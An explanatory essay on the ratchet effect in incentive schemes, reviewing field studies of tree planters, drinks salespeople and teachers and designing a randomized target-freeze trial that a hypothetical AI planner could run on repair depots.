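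People whose own output counted produced 15% less, and over a third of them stopped right at the limit. Judging the group's output instead nearly removed the effect, because each member could work at full speed and hope that others would slow down. Letting members talk for three minutes brought much of the effect back. Pooling records to encourage honest reporting should therefore help a planner less with a team that shares an office than with strangers.

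Participants knew the exact limit and penalty, so these results probably overstate how much people hold back when a planner's reaction is less predictable. People who held back in the first period were also less productive in the second, probably because they had practiced less, so holding back can reduce people's capacity as well as hide it.

### Tree planters, drinks sellers and teachers

Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, tested the effect at a firm that pays workers for each tree they plant. The manager normally inspects the land, sets a higher rate if it is steep or rocky, and keeps that rate until the block is finished. For the experiment, he told planters that he hadn't had time to inspect a new block. He said they would start at 16 cents a tree, and he would raise the rate if they planted less than they had on a similar block. In fact, he had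 chosen the two blocks because they were alike, so any rise would be a pure gain for the planters.

Allowing for the weather, output fell by 19% overall. It fell by 15% on a small block that would take about five days to plant, and by almost 40% on a larger one that would take ten. The theory predicts this difference, because planters on the larger block had longer to benefit from a higher rate. Output recovered after the manager raised the rate to 20 cents, but planters on the larger block still averaged only 1,649 trees a day, compared with 1,821 on the earlier block at the lower rate. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may not have wanted to reveal that they had been holding back.

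The experiment was small, with 15 planters on one block and 8 on the other, and the manager matched the blocks by judgement instead of choosing them at random. It also relied on misleading the planters. A planner that misled its producers to test their honesty could lose the trust it needs to get honest reports.

Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, used a reorganisation at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. Before August 2016, supervisors in about half of its sales units set each salesperson's monthly goal as they saw fit, and some raised goals after good months much more than others did. The company then moved everyone to one published formula:

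Goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year

The ratchet became weaker for some salespeople and stronger for others, so the researchers could compare how their sales changed. When ratcheting fell by one standard deviation, a typical difference between supervisors, sales rose by 19% on average. Salespeople responded immediately, and the less educated reacted as much as others.

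The new formula still has a strong ratchet. Its weights add up to one, so each extra case sold now eventually adds a case to later goals. With interest at 10% a year, someone who earned the same commission on every case above the goal would keep only about 5% of it after accounting for the higher later goals. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing the ratchet completely would raise sales by 34% to 39%, but they treat this as an upper limit because no firm can credibly promise never to use past results.

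They also found that sales fell twice as much when ratcheting went from none to some as when it went from average to high. Weitzman's formula implies a similar pattern, since adding just a tenth of the surplus to the next target costs the manager half of the bonus. An organisation that slightly weakens a strong ratchet may therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that it never had a problem.

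Steady underperformance is harder to interpret, because holding back by the same amount every year produces the same records as a badly set target. Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, avoided this problem by comparing schools that would face the consequences of good results for different lengths of time.

From the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina paid a bonus to all staff at schools where pupils' test scores grew enough. Targets depended on the pupils' earlier scores, so excellent teaching in grade five made the grade six target harder. A school that taught pupils up to grade eight had to meet that harder target itself, but if a school stopped at grade five, the pupils' next school had to meet it.

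Macartney compared grade five scores in the two kinds of school before and after the scheme began, using grade four to account for other trends. The scheme raised scores in schools that ended at grade five by 4.7% to 5.9% of a standard deviation relative to the other schools. This is modest but not trivial compared with the 8% to 15% that other research attributes to teachers. More than half of the gap seemed to come from teachers' effort, and the rest from principals moving better teachers between grades.

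A planner can use this method without changing anyone's targets. If salespeople swap territories every January, those due to move should slow down less in December than those staying. They may also neglect customers they won't see again, so higher sales in December don't prove rotation is a good idea.

### Why the studies disagree

Senior managers in the surveys seemed to face no ratchet, while planters and salespeople reacted strongly to one. Much of the difference probably comes from how their employers respond to good results. *Reversing the ratchet effect*, Strategic Finance's account of research by Bol and Lill, compares bank managers who had already met their yearly target. Where trust between manager and supervisor was low, performance fell to 87% of the previous quarter's. Where the supervisor trusted the manager and didn't raise the target, performance rose by 2%. But supervisors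 may also come to trust managers who don't slow down, so this doesn't prove that trust alone keeps people working.

*Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, by Bouwens and Kroos, found that shop managers also eased off. Those with strong sales in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the last one, and were then more likely to beat the following year's target. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* (2018) reports that firms tend to give peers' results more weight when evaluating managers who work in conditions very like their peers'. Those managers then have more reason to keep working all year, because their new targets don't depend only on their own results.

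Competition may explain other differences. In 1999 Allen and Lueck found little evidence of a ratchet in American farm tenancies, where tenants and landowners may have plenty of alternatives. By contrast, CCU dominates its industry in Chile, so its salespeople have fewer other employers who could use their skills. But Allen and Lueck compared existing contracts and had to assume that landowners' choice of tenants didn't affect the results, so their finding may reflect their method as much as it reflects farming.

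People also have to understand a ratchet before they can respond to it. A 2024 study by Abeler, Huffman and Raymond showed that incentives spread over time can be too complex for many workers to grasp. Bojilov and colleagues contrast the newly hired workers in that study with their own experienced salespeople. If an AI planner's updating rule is opaque, people might therefore hold back little in the first year and much more once they have worked out the rule.

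### Signs in the planner's own records

The easiest sign to check is bunching, where an unusual number of producers finish just above their targets. Suppose 60 of 200 depots finish between 100% and 102% of target, and only 10 finish between 98% and 100%. If good forecasting were the only cause, about as many depots would finish just below target as just above it. But the extra depots above target could have either stopped early or made a last push to reach it, so bunching alone doesn't show that they held back.

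The planner can check whether depots are holding back by looking at which results are rarer than usual. If far fewer depots than usual finish at 103% to 110% of the target, some capable depots have probably stopped early. If the shortage is just below 100%, depots that would have missed the target have probably worked harder or falsified their figures, as Soviet managers did.

Company executives sometimes seem to push up their reported earnings to reach a target. *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty* (Kim, Matějka and Park, 2023) cites evidence that many more firms narrowly beat their earnings targets than narrowly miss them, and that the firms that narrowly beat them tend to use more flattering accounting and cut optional spending. A planner would be wrong to treat this bunching as a sign of hidden capacity and raise the targets.

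A surge of work at the end of the period can also wrongly suggest that people held back earlier. Artz, Böke and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets*, studied 511 sales staff at a European clothing chain who earned a bonus for meeting a monthly target. The chain set all twelve targets once a year and didn't revise them. Even so, targets that staff could still reach with effort had almost twice as much effect on their work after 60% of the month as after 30%, and the effect doubled again by the 90% mark. People work harder near a deadline because they can see that a few more sales will decide the bonus.

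A slowdown among people who are already ahead is more suspicious. Bojilov and colleagues measured this at CCU after all salespeople had moved to the formula. The baseline in the table is the daily sales of people who had reached less than 80% of their monthly goal.

| Share of monthly goal already reached | Daily sales |
|---|---|
| 80–90% | 8.3% lower |
| 90–100% | 11.8% lower |
| 100–110% | 18.1% lower |
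| 110–120% | 23.4% lower |
| Over 120% | 27.0% lower |

The figures control for the salesperson, the type of drink, the month and the day of the month. But CCU's commission stops rising at 125% of the goal, so salespeople close to that point had little reason to sell more, even if doing so wouldn't raise their next goal. Shops that had stocked up early may also have needed less later in the month. These explanations fit the slowdown above 120% better than the one that began at 80%, when salespeople still had most of their bonus to earn. In a 2017 document, a union called the company's goal-setting a "brake on sales", which supports the researchers' interpretation, although a union in negotiations also has a reason to complain about goals.

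Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among executives, whose firms often had a weak fourth quarter after an unusually strong third. Results tend to fall back after an exceptional quarter anyway, so the researchers compared these reversals with ones earlier in the year. The fourth-quarter reversal was strongest when the yearly target was moderately hard, and weaker when the target was very easy or very hard. If luck were the only cause, the difficulty of the target shouldn't matter.

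### Freezing targets at random

If an AI planner sees signs that its repair depots are holding back, it should freeze the targets of some depots, chosen at random, and compare their output with that of the others. If it froze every depot's target at once, a jump in output might come from new tools or rising demand.

The planner has 60 depots, pays a fixed bonus for each repair above the target, and normally adds half of any surplus to the next year's target. At the start of the year it picks 30 depots at random and promises that nothing they do this year will affect any later target. The other 30 stay under the usual rule. The planner leaves the current year's targets unchanged in both groups, because changing them could affect how people work even without a ratchet.

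| | Repairs a week before the trial | Repairs a week during the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 depots with frozen targets | 80 | 92 | +12 |
| 30 depots with updated targets | 80 | 84 | +4 |

Without the second group, the planner would have attributed all 12 extra repairs a week to the freeze. Judging by the updated depots, 4 of those would have happened anyway, so the freeze's estimated effect is 8 repairs a week, or 10% of earlier output.

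Chance could also produce a gap between the groups. If the change in output varies between depots with a standard deviation of 10 repairs, the margin of error is about 5, and the true effect probably lies between 3 and 13. With only 10 depots in each group, the margin would be about 9, and the planner couldn't rule out that the freeze had no effect. Even a clear result is an average, so the planner couldn't tell from it which depots were holding back.

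Depots may also move work between the groups. An updated depot that sends four repairs a week to a frozen one keeps its own target down and can share the extra bonus. If every pair did this, the gap would be 8 repairs even though nobody worked harder. The planner can check for this by comparing the updated group with depots in a distant region that stayed under the usual rule. If those depots also rose from 80 to 84, the updated group behaved normally and the gain is real. If they rose to 88, the whole gap could be work moved between depots.

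Work can also move between years, since a depot with a frozen target has a reason to bring jobs forward into the year that doesn't count toward later targets. The planner should therefore keep measuring output after the freeze ends and subtract any dip from the gain seen during the freeze. It should also count repairs that customers send back, in case depots have traded quality for speed.

Where depots share a supervisor or their staff talk to each other, the planner should freeze whole districts. This makes it harder for depots to swap work and stops one depot from resenting its neighbour's better terms. But if results at depots in the same district tend to rise and fall together, 60 depots in 12 districts give the planner little more than 12 independent comparisons, so the margin of error grows.

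The freeze will work only if producers believe the planner will honour it. If they expect the planner to use this year's results a year late, a $100 bonus for an extra repair is worth about $24 to them instead of the usual $17, and they will barely change what they do. CCU wrote its new formula into labour contracts, which may be one reason its salespeople responded at once. An AI planner could likewise put the promise in a contract and have an outside body hold each depot's results from that year and release only group averages.

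The trial also needs enough time, because depots may take months to regain unused skills, and staff who have claimed for years that 80 repairs a week was their limit may be embarrassed to reach 100. The planner can learn more by freezing targets for one year at some depots and three years at others. If depots hold back because they fear higher targets later, they should be more willing to invest in better methods under the longer freeze.

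### Comparing reports with audited capacity

The same trial can test whether people report honestly. After telling the depots which group they are in, the planner asks each for its capacity. At the end of the year, an engineer measures the capacity of ten randomly chosen depots from each group.

| | Reported capacity | Audited capacity | Left out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen targets | 94 | 100 | 6 |
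| Updated targets | 85 | 100 | 15 |

The updated depots left out 9 more repairs than the frozen ones, and that difference is the best estimate of how many repairs depots hide because they fear a harder target. The planner shouldn't call the remaining 6 a lie, because the engineer may have measured a pace that nobody could keep up all year, or the depots may have allowed for breakdowns. Some may also have gained capacity after they reported.

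If the planner audited only the updated depots, it would wrongly attribute all 15 to the ratchet. If the engineer gave the planner each depot's figure, the audit itself would give depots a reason to expect a harder target, so the planner should receive only the two averages.

Targets may still make people hold back even if the trial finds no difference between the groups. An outside surveyor should ask staff at the frozen depots what they expect to happen to their targets when the freeze ends. If most of them expect an increase based on this year's results, the trial has tested whether they trust the planner, and it is still unknown what they would do if they trusted it.
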